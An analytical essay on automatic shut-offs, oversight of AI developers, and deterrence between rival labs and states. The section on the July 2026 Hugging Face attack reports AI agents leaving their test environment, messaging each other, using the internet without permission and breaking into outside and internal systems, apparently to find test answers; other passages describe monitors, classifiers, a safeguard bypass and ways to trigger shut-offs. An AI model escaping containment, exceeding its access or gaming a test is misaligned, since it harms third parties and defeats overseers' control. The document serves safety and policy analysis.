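With outside auditors, a developer is not the only judge of whether it has kept its promise. OpenAI uses third parties to test capabilities when it thinks a release warrants it and when this is "available and feasible", so the company decides when it is audited. Anthropic's policy goes a little further since version 3.2, which, according to Anthropic (2026), lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request an external review and approve the reviewers. An auditor with full access could have told the public whether OpenAI had a Critical standard in August 2026. But if auditors can only report, management still decides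 whether to halt.

The remaining check is OpenAI's board. The directors can already reverse the chief executive, but they have to act against a decision he has made, partly on information he supplies. Formal authority may also have little effect under pressure. In November 2023 the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

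It would help if work on a model stopped automatically once an outside evaluator reported that the model might be Critical, and resumed only if a majority of directors voted for it and published their reasons. Management would then need the board's agreement to continue, whereas now the board has to step in to stop the work. The directors could still give way, but they would have to put their names to the decision. The evaluator would also need a contract that the chief executive could not cancel.

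## Automatic shut-offs for deployed AI systems

A deployed model can do damage within minutes and a board vote can take days, so some safeguards have to act before any executive knows something is wrong. Monitoring software can suspend a session or an account. A staged release can go back to the previous version once incidents pass a limit, and permission to run a model can lapse unless somebody renews it. All of these are fail-safe because they stop the system when in doubt. But a mistaken stop still does harm, which grows with the number of people who rely on the system.

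### The 2023 framework

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) applies the methods that cybersecurity teams use against intruders to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. It lists five kinds of correction a developer can make: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, forbidding high-stakes uses, and shutting the model down. To act quickly, the developer has to decide in advance what will trigger a correction, who will make the decision, and what customers can fall back on.

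The framework allows both automatic and manual triggers. It uses automatic triggers for failures that spread too fast for people to follow and for promises a company might be tempted to break when the time comes, and manual triggers for dangers for which nobody has set a threshold. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, attackers are defeating a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. Software immediately removes the flagged users, but managers hold an emergency meeting before they withdraw the model.

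These corrections work only while the developer controls access. Once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the developer can't suspend their accounts or take the model back.

### What exists in 2026

Anthropic's model Fable 5 has an automatic stop for individual requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request as possible help with a cyberattack, the service blocks Fable 5's answer, tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user can keep using the service. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless.

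OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user if it detects signs that the model is crossing a boundary. The user can resume the work after a false alarm. The monitor follows the whole session because a series of steps can be dangerous even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted, so OpenAI paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added the monitor.

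Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. But the company had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so the replay is weak evidence about failures of a new kind. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

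Letting the user resume the session makes sense when the danger comes from the model and the user is an employee who wants to avoid trouble. It would be useless if the user were the attacker, which is why Fable 5's users cannot waive a block.

Staged release is routine in ordinary software. A company gives a new version to a small share of its users, and the system returns those users to the old version if crashes pass a limit. Serious misuse of an AI model is harder to catch this way because it is rare. Suppose that one session in a million leads to a serious incident and that the first stage covers 100,000 sessions a day. The company would expect one incident every ten days and would need to wait about 30 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Misuse can also go unnoticed for weeks, and reverting helps only if the old version is safer.

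A model with an expiring licence stops unless somebody renews the licence, just as some trains stop unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal, whereas a monitored model runs until something goes wrong. Researchers have proposed building the licence check into AI chips, which would run large workloads only while they held a valid, digitally signed licence. This could restrict the use of even a stolen model, provided the thief had to run it on such chips.

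The length of the licence determines how soon a chip stops once renewals end. Suppose a chip renews a 24-hour licence every hour. If the issuer refuses to renew it, the chip can run for up to 24 more hours. If the issuer's servers break down, users have at least 23 hours before any chip stops. A two-hour licence would stop a dangerous model much sooner, but a breakdown lasting little more than an hour could then halt every chip that depends on the issuer.

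| Shut-off | Trigger | Default action | Override | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | Request or answer looks harmful | Block; older model answers | Developer only | In public use at Anthropic |
| Session monitor | Signs that the model is crossing a boundary | Session pauses | User | In limited internal use at OpenAI |
| Account suspension | Flagged misuse | User loses access | Developer | Automatic version set out in the 2023 framework |
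| Staged release | Incidents pass a limit | Previous version returns | Developer | Routine for software faults; proposed for AI safety limits |
| Software licence | Valid permission missing or expired | Servers refuse requests | Whoever signs the permission | Proposed |
| Chip licence | Licence expires | Chip stops or slows down | Licence issuer | Proposed |

### A tripwire that executives cannot waive

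*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, September 2026) proposes a release rule that leaves executives no discretion once a model has breached a critical limit. Each model receives a composite safety score out of 100, which the system multiplies by 0 if the model has breached any critical limit and by 1 otherwise. The result must be at least 80 for the model to be released. A model that scores 95 but breaches one critical limit therefore ends with zero, and the release stops.

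Servers enforce the decision by refusing all requests to a model that lacks a digital token. The system issues the token only after the model has passed its tests and named officials have signed with their personal keys. If the officials had to sign again every month, the token would expire whenever they did not. After release, software would track warning signs, such as successful attempts to get round the safeguards, and would switch to a simpler fallback model if these exceeded a set limit.

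The proposal is untested. Amin and colleagues reviewed 130 earlier studies to support it, but a review of other people's safeguards cannot show how often this one would stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. The multiplication makes false stops more likely as the list of limits grows. With 20 critical limits and a 1 percent chance of a mistaken breach on each, the chance that a safe model fails at least one is

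1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent,

assuming that the errors are independent. A company that lost nearly one safe release in five would soon want looser limits. Discretion would then return through whoever writes the limits, although writing them in advance is still better than arguing about them on the eve of a release.

A gate on release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026.

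### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
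| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI, with no known link to Hugging Face |
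| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version from the same family, which it had missed |

No one identified the source of the break-in until nine days after it began, a week after it had ended. OpenAI made the connection partly because Hugging Face recognised the stolen credentials that OpenAI had found. The test was stopped on 20 July, too late to protect Hugging Face, and by then agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored there.

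The sensors partly worked. A tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and staff investigated and traced the activity to the right test. They let the test run because the default was to continue unless somebody decided otherwise. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". There is little independent evidence about the decision to let the test run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July.

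OpenAI paused some training, tightened its network controls, extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning and adopted the 30-minute rule for clearing severe alerts. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and tools to halt every test of a given type at once. Those tools would be useful because one version of the model ran for days after staff had reported that the whole family was shut down.

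If the 30-minute rule had existed on 27 June, staff could hardly have called the alert false, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. If somebody had classed the alert as severe, staff would have been expected to pause the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

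An automatic stop would have achieved no more than the manual one did in the events of 5 to 7 July, because the mistake was restarting the tests. OpenAI stopped them, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and started again two days later, but the managers in charge of the response had not grasped the significance of the messages between agents. The 2023 framework included a stricter option, under which a withdrawn model stays off until an independent review approves its return. OpenAI now restarts the affected work case by case under new restrictions, but it still makes those decisions itself.

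### A thousand false stops a day

OpenAI's experience is an argument for stopping sooner, but a company that stops on weaker evidence will stop more often by mistake. Suppose a public service handles 10 million sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its detector wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless ones. The number of false stops is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 a day.

Suppose a detector wrongly stops about 1,000 sessions a day and catches nine of the ten that are dangerous. Only about one stop in 112 is then correct, because real dangers are so rare, as with nuclear alarms.

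Stopping individual sessions can still make sense. If a lost session costs its user $1 on average, the false stops cost $1,000 a day. Stopping sessions is justified if each of the nine correct stops prevents more than about $110 of harm, and a serious cyberattack would easily do more harm than that. Most of the thousand users can try again, use another model or ask for a review.

The same detector cannot sensibly control the whole service. If a single flag could close it, false alarms would close it every 86 seconds on average. The company would have to set a higher limit, such as 100 flagged sessions in an hour. False alarms would average about 42 an hour, and if they were independent, they would almost never reach 100 by chance. But they often have a common cause. An update to a popular app might change the wording of its requests and triple the false-positive rate for an afternoon. The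 detector would then flag about 125 harmless sessions an hour, enough to close the service.

The limit would also miss some of the worst cases. One person getting help with a biological weapon adds a single flag to the hourly count, while a thousand schoolchildren trying to provoke rude answers might add hundreds.

Closing the service for a day would prevent 10 million sessions, a loss of $10 million on the same assumption. If only one such closure in ten were a response to a real danger, the company would lose $100 million for every danger it stopped. Some dangers are far worse than a $100 million loss, so a developer should be able to close the whole service. But somebody first has to look at what the flagged users were doing, because a count of flags does not show this. Meanwhile, software can automatically suspend the accounts involved, slow down the service or switch off a single feature,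 all at much lower cost.

### When a whole service stops

Fable 5 users lost all access to the model for 19 days in the summer of 2026. Anthropic released it on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

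The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could all reproduce the one working attack in the report. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in having the order lifted. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. A US official did confirm that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*.

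Officials ordered this stop, but an automatic one could go wrong in the same way. The order applied to only some users, and the only available switch cut off all of them. A developer that can't tell its users apart will have to cut off too many people whenever it has to cut off any. Checking every user's identity would fix this but reduce their privacy.

The stop probably did less damage than it could have, because Fable 5 was three days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two early withdrawals. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. A model becomes harder to withdraw the longer it stays in service, because more businesses build on it.

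The cost per session also varies widely around the $1 average. Someone writing an essay can wait until tomorrow, but an emergency dispatcher may have nobody to take over if the software stops working. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping a list of safety-critical customers who stay connected when others lose access, and giving them simpler systems or human operators to fall back on. The list would need strict limits, because every customer would have a reason to claim a place on it. Advance notice of a planned stop would help these users prepare, but it might also set off a rush like the one in Shanghai.

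### Provoking a shut-off

Attackers could shut down a service by deliberately triggering its automatic stop. With the limit of 100 flagged sessions an hour, a service with 10 million sessions a day already reaches about 42 through normal false alarms. A competitor, a hostile state or a teenager could close it by sending 58 suspicious requests in an hour.

Smaller shut-offs have a smaller version of the same weakness. Somebody who took over a hospital's account could misuse it until the developer suspended the hospital's access. An attacker could also try to disable the servers that renew licences, and short licences would make that attack more effective.

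Developers can reduce the danger of attackers deliberately triggering a shut-off by limiting the automatic response to the accounts that caused it. If suspicious requests come from 20 new accounts, the system should suspend only those 20. Any threshold for a service-wide shut-off could count established customers rather than sessions, so that an attacker would need to take over many accounts to reach it. For important customers, switching to a weaker model is a better default than cutting off access, because an attacker gains less by triggering it.

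None of this works if attackers are hard to tell apart from other users. In the framework's scenario about failing filters, the company considers keeping its approved customers connected, but closes the whole service because attackers might break into those customers' accounts. An automatic rule that exempted those customers would have left that route open.

### Who should hold the override

Executives and their staff know the system best and can reverse a false stop within minutes, but they also lose money for as long as the stop lasts. Someone who wants a whole model back in service should therefore not be the only one who decides that it is safe. A user who can resume a paused session has a similar, smaller conflict of interest because he wants the work finished, but this hardly matters, since the monitor can pause the session again.

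The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it three days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the department could issue such an order after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

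The bill described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* would require companies to build the means to stop a model, cut off users' access and suspend accounts. The maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, so a developer whose model brought in more than that would still take in more each day than it paid in fines. The fine would deter smaller companies much more than the largest, since the bill covers companies with as little as $500 million in annual revenue from such systems, or about $1.4 million a day.

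An outside authority also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. In July 2026 the department could not have stopped OpenAI's agents during the break-in, because OpenAI itself did not know they were responsible. The bill would require companies to report incidents, but they can only report what they have discovered. Outsiders are therefore poorly placed to order the initial shutdown, though better placed to decide whether a model should return to service.

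The power to stop an AI system can be separate from the power to restart it. Software or any member of a small duty team could stop a session, a test or a feature without asking permission, but restarting a model after a serious incident would require approval from a reviewer the company could not dismiss. Under this arrangement, OpenAI's staff could still have stopped the cyber tests on 5 July, but someone with no stake in the results would have had to agree before the tests resumed on 7 July.

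Outsiders can make mistakes too, as Anthropic believes they did with Fable 5. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". One way to combine speed with such a process is to make emergency orders expire automatically. An order to stop a whole service could lapse after three days unless an independent panel renewed it and published its reasons. Under that rule, officials would have had to produce their evidence against Fable 5 by 15 June.

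## Guaranteed responses between rival AI developers and states

A developer that stops a model, by choice or on a government's order, has to consider rivals who continue. Perimeter was said to let a Soviet leader wait because retaliation would follow anyway. The equivalent for an AI developer would be confidence that nobody will take the lead while it waits. A long enough lead would provide that confidence, as would a promise from rivals to stop too or a threat that made it pointless for them to continue.

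### Does waiting mean losing?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If both betray, however, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome to one developer.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
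|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Developer races | 4 | 2 |

A developer scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each. Assurance alone would not help, because a developer certain that its rival would pause would still do best by racing.

But suppose racing alone is worth only 2.5, since the winner might lose control of what it builds. Each developer then prefers to pause if the other does. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

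3q + (1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3.

This resembles the threshold for a leader facing a doubtful warning, and assurance again works by raising q. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that calls this situation "Trust". The model also covers races in which both sides press on regardless, or the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for an agreement. President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies that the gain is about as large as it could be.

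The fear of losing may be exaggerated, at least between countries. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated research would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. These estimates depend on how much Chinese companies gain by following, which is hard to measure from outside.

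A national lead does little for a company whose closest rivals are also American. Measures that reassure the leading country can also alarm the one behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI progress but also supports tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models. If those controls doubled the American lead, the United States could pause more comfortably, but China would have more reason to think that pausing was too risky.

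### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses the fear of losing to a rival with an unusually generous commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

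This promise would mainly reassure the leading project, whose managers could spend longer on safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake them. But they would have to believe the promise, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, deciding both whether the other project shares its values and how likely that project is to succeed. Nobody can measure that probability, so OpenAI could estimate it at 45 percent, too low to trigger the promise, and keep competing.

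The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. When the leading companies are a few months apart, evidence that one of them will probably succeed within two years is also evidence that OpenAI will. If two rivals were close, OpenAI would have to choose which to help.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but in April the company had published new principles that, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, do not mention stepping aside. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that the company's focus has moved towards economic and social questions. OpenAI also has a rule that lets it relax its safeguards after a rival does, which the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez paraphrases in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." A rival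 would be unwise to rely on the charter and slow down.

### Pausing only if others pause

A reciprocal pause is a smaller commitment for a company than a unilateral one, because the company promises to stop only while its rivals also stop. A developer that makes this pledge alone loses nothing, since the condition is never met. If every developer makes it, none has to fear being the only one to stop.

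The pledge works only if the developers can detect cheating quickly. Suppose the values in the table are monthly gains and two developers agree to pause for a year. A developer that cheats gets 4 a month until the other notices and 2 a month afterwards, compared with 3 a month for keeping the agreement. It therefore gains by cheating if the other takes more than six months to notice. The real limit is probably shorter, because a developer that used the time to automate its research would keep the advantage after its rival found out.

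The best-known proposals of 2026 do not include such a pledge. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter commits nobody to stop, and it proposes no method of checking because, according to its signatories, the means do not exist. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare by defining when automated research is likely to pose severe risks and giving companies incentives to move resources to safer work once they pass that point. Governments would also fund technology that lets parties who distrust each other verify an agreement. Fist and his co-authors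 are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more definite way to check companies' safety practices. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could verify its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI soon followed. The next steps are common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic did not promise to slow down if others did. Starting with the evaluators still makes sense, because a reciprocal pause would need them in place on its first day.

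Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. This objection is serious if evaluators are supposed to enforce good behaviour on their own, but weaker for a reciprocal pause, where the penalty for cheating is that everyone else starts again. For that penalty to work, the evaluators would have to see every large training run and be free to tell a company's rivals what they had seen. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi reports that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

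More participants make assurance harder. If a company has five rivals and each has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent,

which is below the two-thirds that a developer needed in the earlier example.

Companies also face a legal obstacle. Amodei has acknowledged that an agreement to slow down might breach antitrust law unless the government issued a waiver, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of making such an agreement. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include regular meetings on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the provision for meetings might serve as the waiver. Until a court or the government confirms this, company lawyers have good reason to advise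 against a reciprocal pledge.

The companies returned to the subject on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that pausing training in September hurt its competitive position, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. It proposes shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has begun to publish its own results. A numerical threshold is harder to reword than a phrase like "substantially accelerating". But a company chooses which model to measure, so without inspectors it could leave out its best one.

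The same day, Amodei asked Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also wanted the government to be able to halt development temporarily. Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. He called this delay very substantial, given that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A law would serve much the same purpose as a reciprocal pledge, because it would bind all American developers at once and none would have to trust another.

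Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's policy no longer promises a pause if the company lacks a significant lead. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that includes every relevant party. The answer matters because a reciprocal pledge can remove the fear of being overtaken, but it cannot persuade someone who would want to continue even if everyone else stopped.

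### What could rival states check?

Amodei's model for a speed limit between states is SALT, the American–Soviet arms limitation talks. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count the missiles SALT limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which they could not detect from a distance. On that precedent, an AI agreement should limit something that outsiders can see.

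Chips are the obvious candidate. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of a research group that favours the idea, describes a "hardwired pause" in which governments would stop the production of chips suitable for training new models and allow chips that can only run approved ones. Older training chips would gradually go out of use. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, and each machine fills 20 lorries and three cargo planes. Training a model well beyond the best current ones would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and a cheat would have to disguise all that activity as ordinary business.

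This plan is easier to verify than a promise about the speed of research, but it would take effect slowly. Both sides would still have their existing training chips at the start, and better methods would let them do more with the same hardware. The plan would therefore be of little use in a crisis unless governments had started on it years before.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in stopping. Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

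### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that will not promise to stop may still be able to threaten one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a theory of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The clearest example of such a bid is a project to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

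Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or fail, because a state could use a superintelligence against them or lose control of it and endanger everybody.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by spying on the project and then secretly interfere with it, for example by corrupting the training data so that the model performs badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also includes destroying chip supply chains among the most extreme steps.

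The threat of sabotage is a strong deterrent when leads are short. Suppose a state is six months ahead and expects sabotage to delay it by eight months. Its bid would leave it two months behind, after it had paid for the project. For the same reason, the laggard could be tempted to sabotage a safe project to overtake the leader, so the leader would need to be able to retaliate.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These are good evidence that states will sabotage a dangerous project, though North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. They are weaker evidence of how two great powers at peace would act, because the Allies were already at war with Germany and neither Iran nor North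 Korea could match the United States.

### Objections to MAIM

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that MAIM is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage to see what the other side is doing. Espionage could plausibly reveal a project's location and size, since hundreds of thousands of chips are hard to hide, but it is less likely to reveal the project's purpose. A government would need a source inside the company to learn whether a large training run was meant to produce a better office assistant or a superintelligence.

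Progress might also be too fast. If AI systems were improving their successors, a project might go from ordinary to unstoppable within weeks, and a rival government would have to notice, deliberate and act in that time. The answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that sabotage is preventive, so rivals attack the project during development and do not wait for a finished system. This gains time but requires them to act when the evidence is weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that one large project in 100 is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of real bids and 10 percent of ordinary projects. The chance that a flagged project is a real bid is

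0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9) ≈ 8 percent,

so about 11 out of 12 acts of sabotage would hit the wrong target.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which is an advantage over a race, but warns of escalation. Better security and surveillance may make secret sabotage impossible. Rivals could then threaten each other only with missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

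Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they are describing incentives states already have, not calling for attacks. They believe that MAIM, if carefully maintained, could discourage dangerous projects and prevent escalation. This answers the charge that they advocate war, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. A company that improves its security against theft also blocks the milder forms of sabotage, and governments are unlikely to ask their own companies to stay vulnerable.

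### What automation would add

Under MAIM, a government would have to decide on each act of sabotage, so the response is not automatic. Automating the decision would add less than it does in nuclear deterrence, where the threat to retaliate is hard to believe. A state that sabotages a bid for dominance is trying to prevent the harm, so it has a reason to carry out its threat when the time comes, and automation would mainly make the response faster.

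A government might, for example, hide code in a rival's data centres that corrupts any training run above a certain size. The code would deter the rival only if the rival knew about it, but then the rival would search for it and remove it. The code could also ruin a large but harmless run. If both countries had planted such code, a malfunction on one side might look like an attack and lead to a real one. A government could also use the threat to back unrelated demands, as a state might with an automated nuclear threat.

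It would be safer to automate a pause on both sides, using the chip licences that researchers have proposed. Both governments would have to sign the licences for both countries' largest training centres every week. If inspectors reported a breach, either government could refuse to sign, and training would stop in both countries within a week. This arrangement is fail-safe, and each side would lose some training time in a false alarm. Neither side would have to fear that it alone had stopped. Each government could use its signature for blackmail, though, so the licences should not cover the chips that run existing services. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had no unlicensed chips, which again depends on controlling the chip supply.

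### Commitments made by AI systems

AI systems may one day make such agreements themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems among the factors that could make dealings between AI systems dangerous. People find it hard to prove that they will keep a promise, but a program might do so by letting the other side read its code.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could solve the prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs that can read each other. One program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise betrays. If both players submit it, both cooperate. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would detect the change and betray. A reciprocal pause between rivals would work the same way if verification were perfect.

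The same ability makes threats more effective. Suppose two AI negotiators are dividing $100, and each can commit itself irrevocably to reject any share below $80. The first to do so leaves the other a choice between $20 and nothing, so both have a reason to commit as early as possible. If they commit at the same moment, no division satisfies both and they get nothing. Human negotiators would probably back down. Systems in charge of cyberattacks or trade sanctions might be unable to, and would then carry out their threats even though neither side's owners wanted that.

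Modern AI models do not fit the simple theory well, because no one can predict what a neural network will do by reading the billions of numbers in it. One model therefore cannot easily prove its intentions to another. A small, readable program that controlled a payment or a chip licence would be a more credible commitment than a promise from the model.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI development has no equivalent of the recognisable moment of attack that nuclear deterrence usually has. A state might sabotage a rival that became 30 percent more capable overnight, yet ignore an improvement of 3 percent in a month. After nine such months, the rival would have gained about the same amount (1.03⁹ ≈ 1.30), with no obvious month in which to act. Governments could agree on a numerical limit, but they would first need a measure of capability that both accepted.

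AI development also involves more rivalries than a standoff between two superpowers. Six companies form 15 pairs of rivals, and some of those companies answer to the same government. If a training run fails, its owner may not know whether the cause was a bug, a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. A state that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong party.

The Soviet Union could in principle wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, because its surviving missiles would still work. A state that waited for equally firm evidence of a rival's superintelligence might have no effective response left. It would have to act on earlier, more ambiguous signs, like a leader who launches on warning.
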